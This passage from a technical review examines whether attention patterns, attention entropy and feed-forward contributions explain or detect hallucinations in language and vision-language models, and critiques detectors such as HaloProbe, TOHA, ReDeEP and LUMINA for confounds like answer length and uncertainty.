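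Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself or the accumulated context causes late errors. Using 500 COCO images and three models, they measured how far through each answer the hallucinated objects appeared. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked the model for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier, and adding more sentences moved them earlier still. They attribute this to the model running out of objects it can recognise and adding plausible ones to complete its description.

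The cropping experiment is the more informative of the two. Extra sentences in the prompt compete with the image for attention, so fading attention could also explain why hallucinations then appear earlier. Cropping adds no text, and LLaVA-1.5 turns every image, cropped or not, into 576 tokens. The cropping result therefore suggests that hallucinations depend on how much recognisable content is left to describe, and not just on how much text the model has written. However, the experiment did not measure attention to the image, which may also have fallen sooner.

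In the same study, each model answered five different prompts about the same image. On average, about 70% of the hallucinated objects appeared in more than one of the five answers. Since the prompts and the preceding text differed, this repetition suggests that something in the image leads the model to name particular false objects, perhaps a blurry shape that it misreads or a kitchen that makes a microwave seem likely.

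Controlling for position would remove much of the relevant variation in attention if long answers cause attention to fade and fading attention causes errors. *HaloProbe*'s result therefore can't rule out that fading attention makes all late words riskier. But if less attention to the image makes a word more likely to be false, words with less attention should also be false more often than other words at the same position, and in the averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B they weren't.

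*NoLan* (2026) provides some evidence that reliance on the image declines, as well as attention to it. It compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without the image at each position, and the two sets generally became more alike further into the answer, though not at every step. This can happen in accurate captions too, since the text "a man riding a" is enough to make "horse" or "bicycle" likely. *NoLan* treats the similarity as an estimate of hallucination risk, so its averages do not show whether false words depend less on the image than correct words at the same position.

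### Particular heads and layers

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and averaging hundreds of them can hide changes in opposite directions. *HaloProbe* therefore trained a classifier on each head's attention separately, along with the model's confidence in its words and simple facts about the caption. With the data balanced so that correct and hallucinated words were equally common at each position, the classifier's AUROC was still 0.877.

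Most of this signal seems to come from attention. Without balancing, the full system scored 0.935. Replacing the attention data with random noise lowered the score to 0.828, while replacing the confidence data lowered it only to 0.929. So individual attention heads contain information about hallucination that position does not explain.

The classifier's results don't show that attention to the image falls during hallucination because, like the lookback classifier, it can use heads whose attention rises as well as heads whose attention falls. Its inputs also include how widely each head spreads its attention, and the attention one step after the word. The signal is also weaker when hallucinated words come early and correct words come late, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a test with hallucinated words from positions 10–30 and correct words from positions 110–130, accuracy was 62.3%, compared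 with 52.7% for a classifier trained without balancing.

Yu and colleagues also found a signal in how much individual heads attend to the tokens before the image, which include the system prompt (standing instructions to the model). They weighted each head by how well it separated the two groups, and the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.82 at the latest token. They interpret this as reliance on language priors. But they chose the weights using the same 2,000 outputs that they scored, which tends to inflate the result. The tokens before the image also include the first token of the input, which is often an attention sink, so more attention there may mean only that a head has little to contribute.

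An older study, *MetaToken* (2024), included position as an input to its detector. In some heads, attention separated real from hallucinated objects, while in others the values for the two overlapped completely. Position added little once the detector had the model's confidence in each word as an input. This doesn't conflict with the later results, because Chen and colleagues tested a different question, whether attention improves on position.

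The pattern also depends on the layer. *HaloProbe* found that in the first ten layers, attention to the image fell quickly as the caption grew and barely distinguished correct words from hallucinated ones. In the last ten, attention stayed fairly stable, and hallucinated words sometimes received more than correct ones. This stability may explain why *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in image attention between real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27 of the same model, even though it did not match words by position. If attention hardly fades in these layers, appearing late has little effect on a word's image attention.

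The content of the attended patches did differ. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the patches for a real suitcase, it gave fragments such as "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". For a hallucinated phone, the model attended to a blurry patch of ground that the lens did not decode as a phone.

The researchers then masked the most attended patches and had the model write the caption again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something in the picture. The other third persisted while attention moved to other regions, as one would expect if language priors were producing them. Masking can change a caption for many reasons, so this ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the model was still using the image when it produced many of its hallucinations.

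### Answer length in text models

Length creates a similar problem for text models, especially when researchers label whole answers instead of individual words. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being false, a four-sentence answer has a 19% chance of containing a falsehood, and a twenty-sentence answer has a 64% chance. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* reports this pattern on RAGTruth, where the hallucination rate of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest.

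*The Illusion of Progress* compared answer length with more elaborate hallucination detectors on questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered without a passage. One score, the average length of several answers to the same question, had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the model's internal states are across several answers, scored 0.75 and 0.69. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely be measuring length.

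These models were not given a document, so falling attention to a source can't explain why their false answers were longer. The paper suggests that models elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and that early mistakes lead to further ones. If the same happens when a model has a document, false answers will be longer and show less attention to the document on average, even if the lower attention did not cause the errors.

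The strength of the effect depends on the task. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using only answer length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding three other features raised this only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing.

One solution is to compare answers of similar length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) grouped answers by length and matched hallucinated answers with non-hallucinated ones in each group. After matching, length alone scored 0.50 to 0.53 in every combination of model and dataset. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* split answers into five equal groups by length and tested detectors within each group. Two uncertainty-based detectors still scored 0.64 to 0.75 on a Mistral model but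 fell to around chance or below on both Llama models.

The head-by-head comparison of passage attention by Matys and colleagues had no control of this kind.

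## Does attention spread out when a model hallucinates?

Attention sometimes spreads out when a model hallucinates, but not reliably. Several studies find that attention is more spread out in wrong answers than in right ones, while others find that it is more concentrated. The result can depend on the model, the attention heads and the correction for length. Even where attention does spread out, this doesn't show that the model has stopped using its source.

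### What entropy measures

Attention entropy is low when a head gives most of its attention to a few tokens, whichever tokens they are. If a head splits its attention equally between "opened" and "1932" in the document that gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, its entropy is 0.69. Its entropy is also 0.69 if it splits its attention equally between two words that the model has just written and gives none to the source.

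The other problem is length, because the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of tokens, from 4.6 at 100 tokens to 6.9 at 1,000. Longer answers tend to contain more errors, so high entropy and errors can occur together even if attention did not cause the errors.

Researchers correct for length in different ways. Ogasa and Arase divide entropy by its maximum. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) subtracts entropy from its maximum, so a high value means concentrated attention. Neither method removes the effect of length for every head. If a head always splits its attention equally between two tokens, dividing gives 0.15 at 100 tokens and 0.10 at 1,000, while subtracting gives 3.91 and 6.21. Both measures rate the head's attention as more concentrated at 1,000 tokens, although it still attends to only two.

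### The attention dispersion study

In *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, More and Pawar (2026) tested whether unstable attention predicts wrong answers to math problems. They ran two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

At each token, they average the attention entropy of the heads in each layer, which gives one number per layer. Their main measure is the standard deviation of these numbers, which shows how much entropy varies across layers at that token. They call it "temporal" dispersion, although it doesn't measure change over time. It also doesn't measure how widely attention is spread. Four layers with entropies of 1, 3, 1 and 3 have a dispersion of 1, while four layers that all have an entropy of 5 have a dispersion of 0, even though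 their attention is much more spread out.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on this measure, averaged over the answer, along with the average and maximum entropy and an attention-based confidence score. They compared it with a classifier that used only the model's output probabilities. The AUROC scores were:

| Benchmark | Model | Output probabilities | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
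| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.582 | 0.658 |

Attention did better in every test, but none of the scores is high, and the test with the largest gain had only 254 cases. More and Pawar give a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.095 for that gain. They calculated the interval by repeatedly splitting the same cases into training and test sets, so it probably understates the uncertainty. They also did not report how well the dispersion measure works alone, so the gain may come mainly from the other features.

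In the classifier for the 3B model, a high maximum entropy predicted a wrong answer, but among answers with the same maximum, a high average predicted a right one. More and Pawar interpret the high maximum as a sudden spike when the reasoning breaks down. If attention simply spread out in wrong answers, a high average should also predict a wrong answer. The two features are probably correlated, though, so the classifier may be using one to correct for the other, as can happen with lookback ratios. Length could also explain the result, because a long solution has more steps at which a spike can occur and a higher maximum possible entropy, and the features aren't corrected for length.

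The study also provides little evidence about hallucination in the sense that matters here, because it targeted wrong final answers. A model that reads the problem correctly but multiplies incorrectly counts the same as one that ignores the problem.

### Evidence that attention spreads out

The best evidence comes from Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. They predicted in advance that wider attention would mean a higher chance of error, then averaged the spread over all heads without training a classifier. Over five models and five datasets, this average spread had a mean AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.586 for the average lookback ratio. However, other simple scores did better on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B.

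The measure is one minus the sum of the squared attention weights. It is 0 when one token gets all the attention, 0.5 when two tokens share it equally, 0.99 when a hundred do and 0.999 when a thousand do. Length therefore has little effect on the scores of heads that already spread their attention widely.

The same number also measures how easily a head's attention weights shift when the scores behind them change slightly. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training stabilizes the heads that carry well-learned associations, so widely spread attention is a sign that the model has not learned the relevant association well. They tested this on successive training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and found that attention spread fell more on questions the model was learning to answer than on others.

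If they are right, wide attention is a sign of weak stored knowledge. That is almost the reverse of the idea that a hallucinating model relies too much on strong stored associations and too little on its input. Both could happen, in different errors, but a high spread score can't count as evidence that the model relied too much on strong associations.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, also found higher entropy in hallucinated text. The difference was clear on HaluEval, which they used for factual hallucinations, and smaller on news summaries. A classifier using only entropy had an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.66 on two 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 for one using only lookback ratios. When they trained the entropy classifier on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell to 0.51 or 0.52.

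In another experiment, the researchers compared correct answers that the model gave with and without retrieved text. Entropy was higher with the retrieved text, which they attribute to the wider range of tokens the model could draw on. The longer prompt also raises the maximum possible entropy. Either way, attention can spread out when a model gets useful information from its input.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports the highest scores for entropy. On HaluEval questions with a supplied passage, first-layer entropy at the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941 in three models. On three other datasets, the best of three layers had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.77. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer.

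Differences in the text of the answers could explain this more simply. The models were reading answers supplied by the benchmark, not writing their own, and a plain comparison of HaluEval's true and false answers is enough to separate them almost perfectly. In the first layer, no head has yet moved information between positions, so entropy there can depend only on the answer's last token, the tokens before it and their positions. If false answers more often ended in a full stop, for example, that alone could produce a difference.

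### Different patterns in different models

*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which contains real Google searches. The models had no source document, and GPT-4 judged their answers.

When Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B hallucinated, their attention was more spread out on average. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B showed little or no difference in entropy, which measures this spread. But when they hallucinated, each position gave more weight to its own token in most heads, especially in later layers. In Llama and Mistral, each position mostly gave less weight to its own token.

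The researchers interpret both patterns as a failure to share context between tokens. They also treated each attention map as a network and calculated its Forman-Ricci curvature, which is low when information has to pass through a bottleneck. In all four models, most heads in the last layer had lower curvature for hallucinated answers, which was the study's most consistent result. However, the researchers' explanation is hard to disprove because it covers both more diffuse attention and more attention to the current token. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish a failure to share context from a lack of knowledge.

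Length could also explain part of the difference in Llama and Mistral. Jalilifard and colleagues define entropy over a head's whole attention map, so for a text of n tokens it equals the average entropy across positions plus about log n, which grows with length. *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers tend to be longer in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models whose attention looked more diffuse here.

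Their classifier performed fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85 using the main set of features, but adding entropy to the other features raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.015 for Phi-4 and 0.008 for Llama. Entropy helped at least as much in Phi-4 even though its average hardly changed there, presumably because attention became more diffuse in some heads and less diffuse in others.

### Copying heads and the first token

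Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, studied models that did have a source. Their detector, TOHA, treats tokens as points and attention as links between them. The length of a link is one minus its attention weight, so strong attention makes a short link. TOHA connects every answer token to the prompt, directly or through other answer tokens, using the set of links with the shortest total length. The score is that total divided by the number of answer tokens. For example, if the links chosen for three answer tokens have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their lengths are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the score is 0.4.

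Only a few heads are needed for this. In the same four heads of Mistral-7B and the same three of Llama-2-7B, hallucinated answers scored higher than grounded ones on every dataset compared. In such heads, hallucinated answers often attended strongly to the first token of the prompt, and grounded answers attended to it less.

Many of these are copying heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. When there is no match, they attend to the first token by default. Binkowski and colleagues similarly argue that attention sinks in the prompt reflect a collapse of attention rather than reliable grounding.

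This change in where attention goes need not make it more spread out. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first of 1,000 tokens and divides the rest equally. Its entropy is about 1.02. The entropy would be the same if the head gave the 0.9 to "1932" in the document, even though it would then be copying the correct year rather than finding nothing to copy.

TOHA's results fit the idea that less information from the source reaches a hallucinated answer. They are also easier to interpret than averages over all heads, because researchers know what copying heads do. But a copying head may also find no match when a model correctly paraphrases its source. This could be why TOHA did better on reading-comprehension questions (AUROC 0.77 to 0.96 over five models) than on summaries (0.56 to 0.69). Even when a copying head finds nothing to copy, the answer did not necessarily come from stored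 knowledge.

### Uniform attention in the first layers

Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ART* that evenly spread attention can cause hallucinations. They found that many heads in the first two layers attend almost equally to all earlier tokens, which they think keeps the model from focusing on relevant information. In each of these layers, their method replaces the attention patterns of the most uniform tenth of the heads (three of 32 in Llama 2) with those of heads that focus on neighbouring tokens.

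Average accuracy across several benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points in seven models, though some individual scores fell. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 51.2% to 54.6%. When the researchers did the reverse and replaced the locally focused patterns with uniform ones, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped to zero.

This shows that the model needs its locally focused heads. Luo and colleagues did not compare attention in right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that uniform attention causes ordinary hallucinations. Uniform heads in the first layers seem to be normal in these models, even when the answers are correct. Masking a few of them had little effect and sometimes improved accuracy, so they may be redundant. If so, the method could work by putting them to use.

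### Attention spread over an image

Vision-language models avoid part of the length problem. The number of image tokens stays fixed while a model writes a caption, so the maximum entropy of its attention over the image does not rise.

Li and colleagues found that attention over the image mostly had low entropy at words for real objects and much higher entropy at words for hallucinated ones. In one example, attention stayed on the computer when the model wrote "computer" but scattered across the image when it wrote "potted plant", which was not there. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its classifier, which uses a measure of scatter from each layer, had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.77.

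*Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) compared real and hallucinated words in captions that MiniGPT-4 and Shikra wrote for 500 COCO images. Attention entropy over the image was higher for hallucinated words in every layer. However, the paper's average entropy measure was higher for real words in certain layers, so the result depends on which part of the attention researchers measure.

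These results support the claim better than most of the text studies, but an object's position in the caption could still be a factor. Models tend to describe small or unclear objects late in a caption, and attention to such objects may be more scattered even when the model names them correctly. The fairest test would compare real and hallucinated objects of similar size at the same position in the caption.

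Attention scattered across an image is still attention to the image. It could occur when a model finds no potted plant in a picture of an office and mentions one because offices usually have them, or when it mistakes several leafy-looking patches for a plant.

### Do these results conflict?

Van Dijk's results seem to contradict those of Ostmeier and colleagues. Van Dijk found that wrong answers tended to have more concentrated attention, mainly among the most extreme values. Classifiers trained on the difference between maximum and actual attention entropy in three models had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95 on four datasets. Both studies used TriviaQA and HotpotQA and included Qwen3 models.

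| Study | Task | Heads | Measure | Pattern in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Questions, claims and mathematics | All, averaged | One minus the sum of squared weights | More spread out |
| van Dijk | Questions and mathematics | All, with a focus on extremes | Maximum entropy minus actual entropy | More concentrated |
| Jalilifard and colleagues | Questions without a source | Averaged by layer | Entropy of the whole attention map | More spread out in two models, little change in two |
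| Bazarova and colleagues | Questions and summaries with a source | A few selected | Length of links to the prompt | More attention to the first token |

The first two results can both be true, because the average concentration across heads can fall while the highest concentration rises. Suppose ten heads each have a concentration of 3 in a right answer, by van Dijk's measure. In a wrong answer, nine of them fall to 2.5 and one rises to 6. The average falls to 2.85, so attention is more spread out overall, but the highest concentration doubles.

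Different corrections for length can also produce opposite results from the same attention. If a head attends equally to 10 of 100 tokens, its entropy is 2.30, which is 2.30 below the maximum. If it attends equally to 20 of 400 tokens, its entropy is 3.00, which is 3.00 below the maximum. The longer text therefore looks more diffuse by plain entropy but more concentrated by van Dijk's measure. Length probably does not explain van Dijk's result on TriviaQA, because prompt length and answer length predicted errors weakly at best, although that check covered only one model and one dataset.

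Some of the signal may come from the question itself. On TriviaQA, van Dijk's measure had an AUROC of 0.87 when it used attention during the answer, and 0.77 when it used only attention within the prompt, before the model had written anything. A question about an obscure person might produce unusual attention and also be more likely to get a wrong answer. Attention would then predict the error without changing when the model hallucinates.

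The differences between models are harder to explain away. Jalilifard and colleagues used the same questions and measures for all four models, but found more diffuse attention only in Llama and Mistral, not in Phi-4 or Qwen3-32B. Their method may exaggerate the effect of length in Llama and Mistral, but their results give no reason to expect wider attention whenever a model hallucinates.

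## Does stored knowledge contribute more to hallucinated text?

Attention weights show which parts of the input a model draws on, but not how much it adds from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Several detectors try to measure that contribution, usually from the feed-forward layers or from how late in the network the predicted word stops changing. Most of them give higher scores to hallucinated text than to text without hallucinations. However, the scores can also rise just because a model is uncertain, and none of the studies isolates recalled facts as the cause.

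### How ReDeEP works

Sun and colleagues designed ReDeEP in 2024 to separate a model's use of a retrieved document from its use of stored knowledge. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat on RAGTruth and focused on cases where the document was accurate and relevant.

To estimate use of the document, ReDeEP takes the 10% of document tokens that a head attends to most and averages their vectors from the final layer. It then compares this average with the final-layer vector of the current token:

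context score = cos(average vector of attended tokens, vector of current token)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A low score could mean that the head attended to the wrong part of the document, or that it attended to the right part but the model lost the information later in its computation.

To estimate use of stored knowledge, ReDeEP applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward layer. The score is the distance between the two predictions:

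knowledge score = JSD(prediction before the layer, prediction after the layer)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two predictions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 0.69 when they have nothing in common. If a layer lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises that of "1937" from 0.1 to 0.5, the JSD between the predictions before and after the layer is 0.10. Sun and colleagues take a large JSD as a sign that the layer has added a lot of stored knowledge.

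When context scores were averaged over whole answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads scored higher in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. Late feed-forward layers changed the prediction more in hallucinated answers. The heads whose context scores best tracked hallucination tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.46).

ReDeEP combines the two scores, but the researchers also tested each one alone. The AUROC scores on RAGTruth, with every token scored separately, were:

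| Model | Knowledge score | Context score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

The knowledge score is better than chance, but it adds only 0.01 to 0.02 to the context score, or 0.04 to 0.10 in a version that scores longer chunks of text. The best token-level detector used anywhere from 10 feed-forward layers in the smaller Llama 2 to 30 of the 32 in Llama 3, so it is hard to attribute the signal to a few late layers that store knowledge.

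### Did the model read the right passage?

Sun and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 hallucinated because it attended to the wrong text or because it attended to the right text and then lost the information. For each hallucinated answer, they split the document into passages and found the one that received the most attention while the model wrote the hallucinated words. They then gave GPT-4o this passage, along with the full prompt, the answer and the reason the answer had been labeled a hallucination. In 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the passage could be evidence of a conflict with the answer.

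If that figure is right, then in cases like the bridge example, the model is usually attending to the sentence with 1932 when it writes 1937. Ignoring the document would then explain only a minority of errors. But the researchers don't report how often GPT-4o would say yes to a random passage, and in a document about one bridge, it might say yes to many. The prompt also described the conflict to GPT-4o, which may have made it more likely to say yes.

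Even if the model did attend to the right passage, something other than stored knowledge may have displaced the information there. The researchers suggest that the cause may be copy suppression heads, which are attention heads that lower the probability of words that appear earlier in the text. If so, the model could have dropped 1932 without using stored knowledge about another bridge.

### What the two scores measure

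Almost by definition, a hallucinated word resembles the source less than a correct one does. If the document gives 1932, the vector for an answer with 1932 will usually be closer to the document's than the vector for an answer with 1937, whatever caused the error. The context score would therefore fall even if the model had relied on the document but confused two dates in it.

The same problem makes the figure of 1,006 heads weaker evidence than it seems. Every head's score depends on the current token's vector, so if that vector is unlike the document as a whole, nearly all the scores fall together, including those of heads whose attention did not change. The chunk version depends even less on the model's internal states, because it uses attention only to choose a passage, which a separate text-embedding model then compares with the answer. To show that the context score measures use of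 the document, researchers would need to compare hallucinations with correct paraphrases that differ from the document's wording just as much.

The knowledge score has a different weakness. It measures how much a layer changes the model's probabilities, but not which answer becomes more likely. Suppose the document gives the year as 1932, and "1932" and "1937" each have a probability of 0.5 before a layer. The score is 0.10 if the layer raises either year to 0.9, so a layer that helps the model use the document can score the same as one that overrides it. And a layer that retrieves "1937" from stored knowledge when that year already has a probability of nearly 1 will score about zero, because it can barely raise the probability further.

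A large change may also mean that the layer is selecting one of two dates that attention retrieved from the document, or processing the grammar of a sentence.

One of the paper's own results shows that the knowledge score is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues took questions that the model had answered truthfully with a document and asked them again without it, to find those the model could answer from memory. On these questions, late feed-forward layers had changed the predictions made with the document less than they did in hallucinated answers, so the knowledge score was low. The researchers see this as support for their account, since a model that uses its document well has no need to add stored knowledge. But the score was low even though the model had the relevant fact stored. A simpler explanation is that the document and the stored fact supported the same word, so the prediction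 settled early and late layers changed it little.

It would have been more useful to compare truthful answers that were in the model's stored knowledge with truthful answers that weren't. It would also have helped to test the model, without a document, on the questions that had led to hallucinated answers.

### Noise and amplification

Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model, replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers in one experiment and multiplying the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten in another. As controls, they made the same changes to nearby heads in the same layers and to neighbouring feed-forward layers. They measured how the changes affected the probability the model assigned to truthful answers it had already written. Changing the copying heads and the selected feed-forward layers had a significantly larger effect than changing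 the controls.

The controls are a strength because they rule out the possibility that any disturbance at that depth would have had the same effect. The attention experiment shows that copying heads matter for truthful answers, which makes sense if those answers repeat the document.

However, neither experiment shows what causes hallucinations, because both used only truthful answers. Making a truthful answer less likely shifts probability to other words, but those could be nonsense as easily as a stored fact. Both experiments also damaged the model, as masking retrieval heads does, so they can't show where ordinary hallucinations start.

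A tenfold increase is also far outside the normal range. If a layer's output is normally a tenth as long as the rest of the residual stream, multiplying it by ten makes it as long as everything else combined. Later layers never received such a vector in training. A better test would be to replace the late feed-forward output in a hallucinated answer with the output from a truthful run and check whether the false word disappears. The researchers did try the opposite adjustment with a remedy called AARF, which strengthens copying heads and weakens late feed-forward layers during generation.

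### LUMINA and the swapped documents

LUMINA, the detector by Yeh and colleagues, calculates its context score by replacing the document with random ones and measuring how much the model's predictions change. This tests context reliance more directly than ReDeEP's score does, and it doesn't involve comparing the answer with the document.

LUMINA measures the change with a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, which takes the similarity of words into account. In the version that the paper uses, the distance reduces to

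context score = ½ × |average word vector with the real documents − average word vector with random ones|²

where each word's vector has length one and counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose the real document gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 and "1937" 0.1, and a random document reverses them. If the two years' vectors have a cosine of 0.8, the score is 0.13. With two unrelated words in place of the years, it would be 0.64. So the score is less sensitive to a changed date than to a changed topic, although a date is just the sort of detail that a document should supply.

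The score can also miss information that the model copied earlier, because both runs contain the same answer so far. If the model copies "1932" from the document and later repeats it, the first copy makes the second likely even with random documents in the prompt. The second "1932" then gets a low context score even though it came from the document.

For stored knowledge, LUMINA measures how late the model settles on its preferred word:

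knowledge score = Σ l × (1 − pₗ/p) / Σ (l/Hₗ)

For each layer l before the last, pₗ is the probability the logit lens gives to the model's eventual top word, p is that word's final probability, and Hₗ is the entropy of the layer's prediction. The ratio pₗ/p cannot exceed 1. The top of the fraction is large when late layers are still far from the final answer.

The score also depends on uncertainty, through the bottom of the fraction. For example, in a model with five layers, the first four might reach 0%, 0%, 50% and 100% of the final probability for one word, so the top is 1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 = 4.5. For another word, they might reach 0%, 0%, 0% and 50%, so the top is 1 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 8. If every layer has an entropy of 2, the bottom is 10/2 = 5 for both words, and the scores are 0.9 and 1.6. The word that settles later gets the higher score, as intended. But if the entropy for the first word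 is 4, its score doubles to 1.8. The score can therefore suggest that the model used more stored knowledge for a word that settled early with more uncertainty than for one that settled late.

This matters because uncertainty often accompanies hallucination, whatever causes the hallucination. Yeh and colleagues tested each part of LUMINA's formula separately. In all four models, the entropy part gave a higher AUROC than the part that tracks settling. In Mistral-7B, for example, the entropy part scored 0.672, the settling part 0.611, and the full formula 0.768.

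### Four tests of validity

Yeh and colleagues derived four predictions that should hold if their scores are valid, and tested them on Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. All four held in every model:

| Prediction | t-statistic in the four models |
|---|---|
| Context score is higher with documents than without | 73 to 94 |
| Context score is higher in summaries than in answers to questions | 6 to 28 |
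| Knowledge score is higher without documents than with them | 91 to 109 |
| Knowledge score is higher when describing data than when summarising | 8 to 16 |

A t-statistic measures how clearly two averages differ given the amount of data. Each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences are statistically significant. If 65,000 tokens were split evenly between two groups, a t-statistic of 6 would correspond to a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations. Tokens from the same answer also aren't independent, so the tests understate the uncertainty. The differences between having documents and having none are much larger, so those two predictions are more convincing.

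A score could also pass all four tests without reflecting the intended quantity, although the researchers reason that it couldn't. For example, a model is usually less certain of the answer without a document. Its intermediate layers would then have higher entropy, so the knowledge score would rise even if it measured only uncertainty. The prediction about describing data also assumes that turning a table of facts into prose needs more stored knowledge than summarising an article does.

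None of the four tests varies what the model knows. A better test would pair similar questions, one about a famous fact and the other about an obscure or invented one, and check whether the knowledge score is higher when the model has something to recall.

LUMINA detects hallucinations well. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.745 to 0.857, compared with 0.727 to 0.806 for ReDeEP, though ReDeEP was slightly ahead on Llama 3. On HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, LUMINA scored 0.915 to 0.990 and ReDeEP scored 0.677 to 0.787. A simple measure of uncertainty nearly matched LUMINA on HalluRAG for the smaller Llama 2 model (0.910 against 0.915) but not for the larger one (0.783 against 0.917). So LUMINA detects something besides uncertainty, which plausibly includes how much the output depends on the documents.

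Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 false alarms from the detector, and it attributed 24% to poor documents and 32% to incorrect labels. When the documents were vague or irrelevant, models sometimes responded that they couldn't answer, or filled in details from stored knowledge without hallucinating. Both kinds of response had low context scores and high knowledge scores. Among 50 hallucinations that the detector missed, 64% were in summaries, where one false detail had little effect on a score averaged over mostly faithful text.

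### Signals from a different model

Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA often works without the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. When they fed Llama 3's answers to the smaller Llama 2 and computed LUMINA from Llama 2's internal states, it detected hallucinations about as well as with Llama 3's own states, or better. Newer models such as Qwen3-4B also worked well on answers that other models had written. This is unexpected if these scores measure how a model came to write a false word, because they should then work best with the internal states of the model that wrote it.

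In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed ReDeEP's scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about companies' financial reports. The average differences were in the same direction as in Llama 2. In hallucinated answers, every attention head had a lower context score, and late feed-forward layers changed predictions more. But heads that copied strongly were no better than others as indicators of hallucination, so that part of Sun and colleagues' account did not hold for this model.

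A classifier trained on these scores had an F1 of 74.7 on Qwen's own answers and 75.4 on answers by GPT-4.1 mini, a much stronger model. In both cases, it caught about 90% or more of the hallucinated answers, but more than a third of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. Asking Qwen whether its own answers were faithful to the document gave an F1 of only 31.5.

Qwen's feed-forward layers cannot show what happened inside GPT-4.1 mini, and a claim that the document doesn't support may be hard for any model to predict. Tan and colleagues defend the method by arguing that an answer based on a document should depend on that document in any model. This is a reasonable basis for a detector, but it also implies that a high knowledge score may reflect a mismatch between the answer and the document, however the original model produced the answer. Models trained on similar data may also share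 many stored associations, which could explain some of the transfer, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Some of the errors in the financial data also have little to do with stored facts. In one example, Qwen calculated a growth rate by dividing −2,161 by 10,327 and answered −20.7% instead of −20.9%. A model can make a division error without recalling anything false. Both the fraction and the percentage were labeled as hallucinated, though, so there may have been more than one mistake.

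### Which answer the layers favour

*FADE* improves on ReDeEP's knowledge score by recording whether each contribution favors the right answer or the wrong one. It tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, using plausible objects for the absent ones. Within each layer, it measured how much more the attention and feed-forward components each raise the score of the right answer than that of the wrong one. If the right answer is "no" and a component raises "no" by 3 and "yes" by 1, its contribution is +2.

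In the 10 wrong predictions, the logit lens often showed the right answer leading in the middle layers before later layers reversed that lead. *FADE* attributes the reversal to language priors in feed-forward layers 16 to 22, which contributed −3.5 on average in the wrong predictions and +8.4 in the correct ones.

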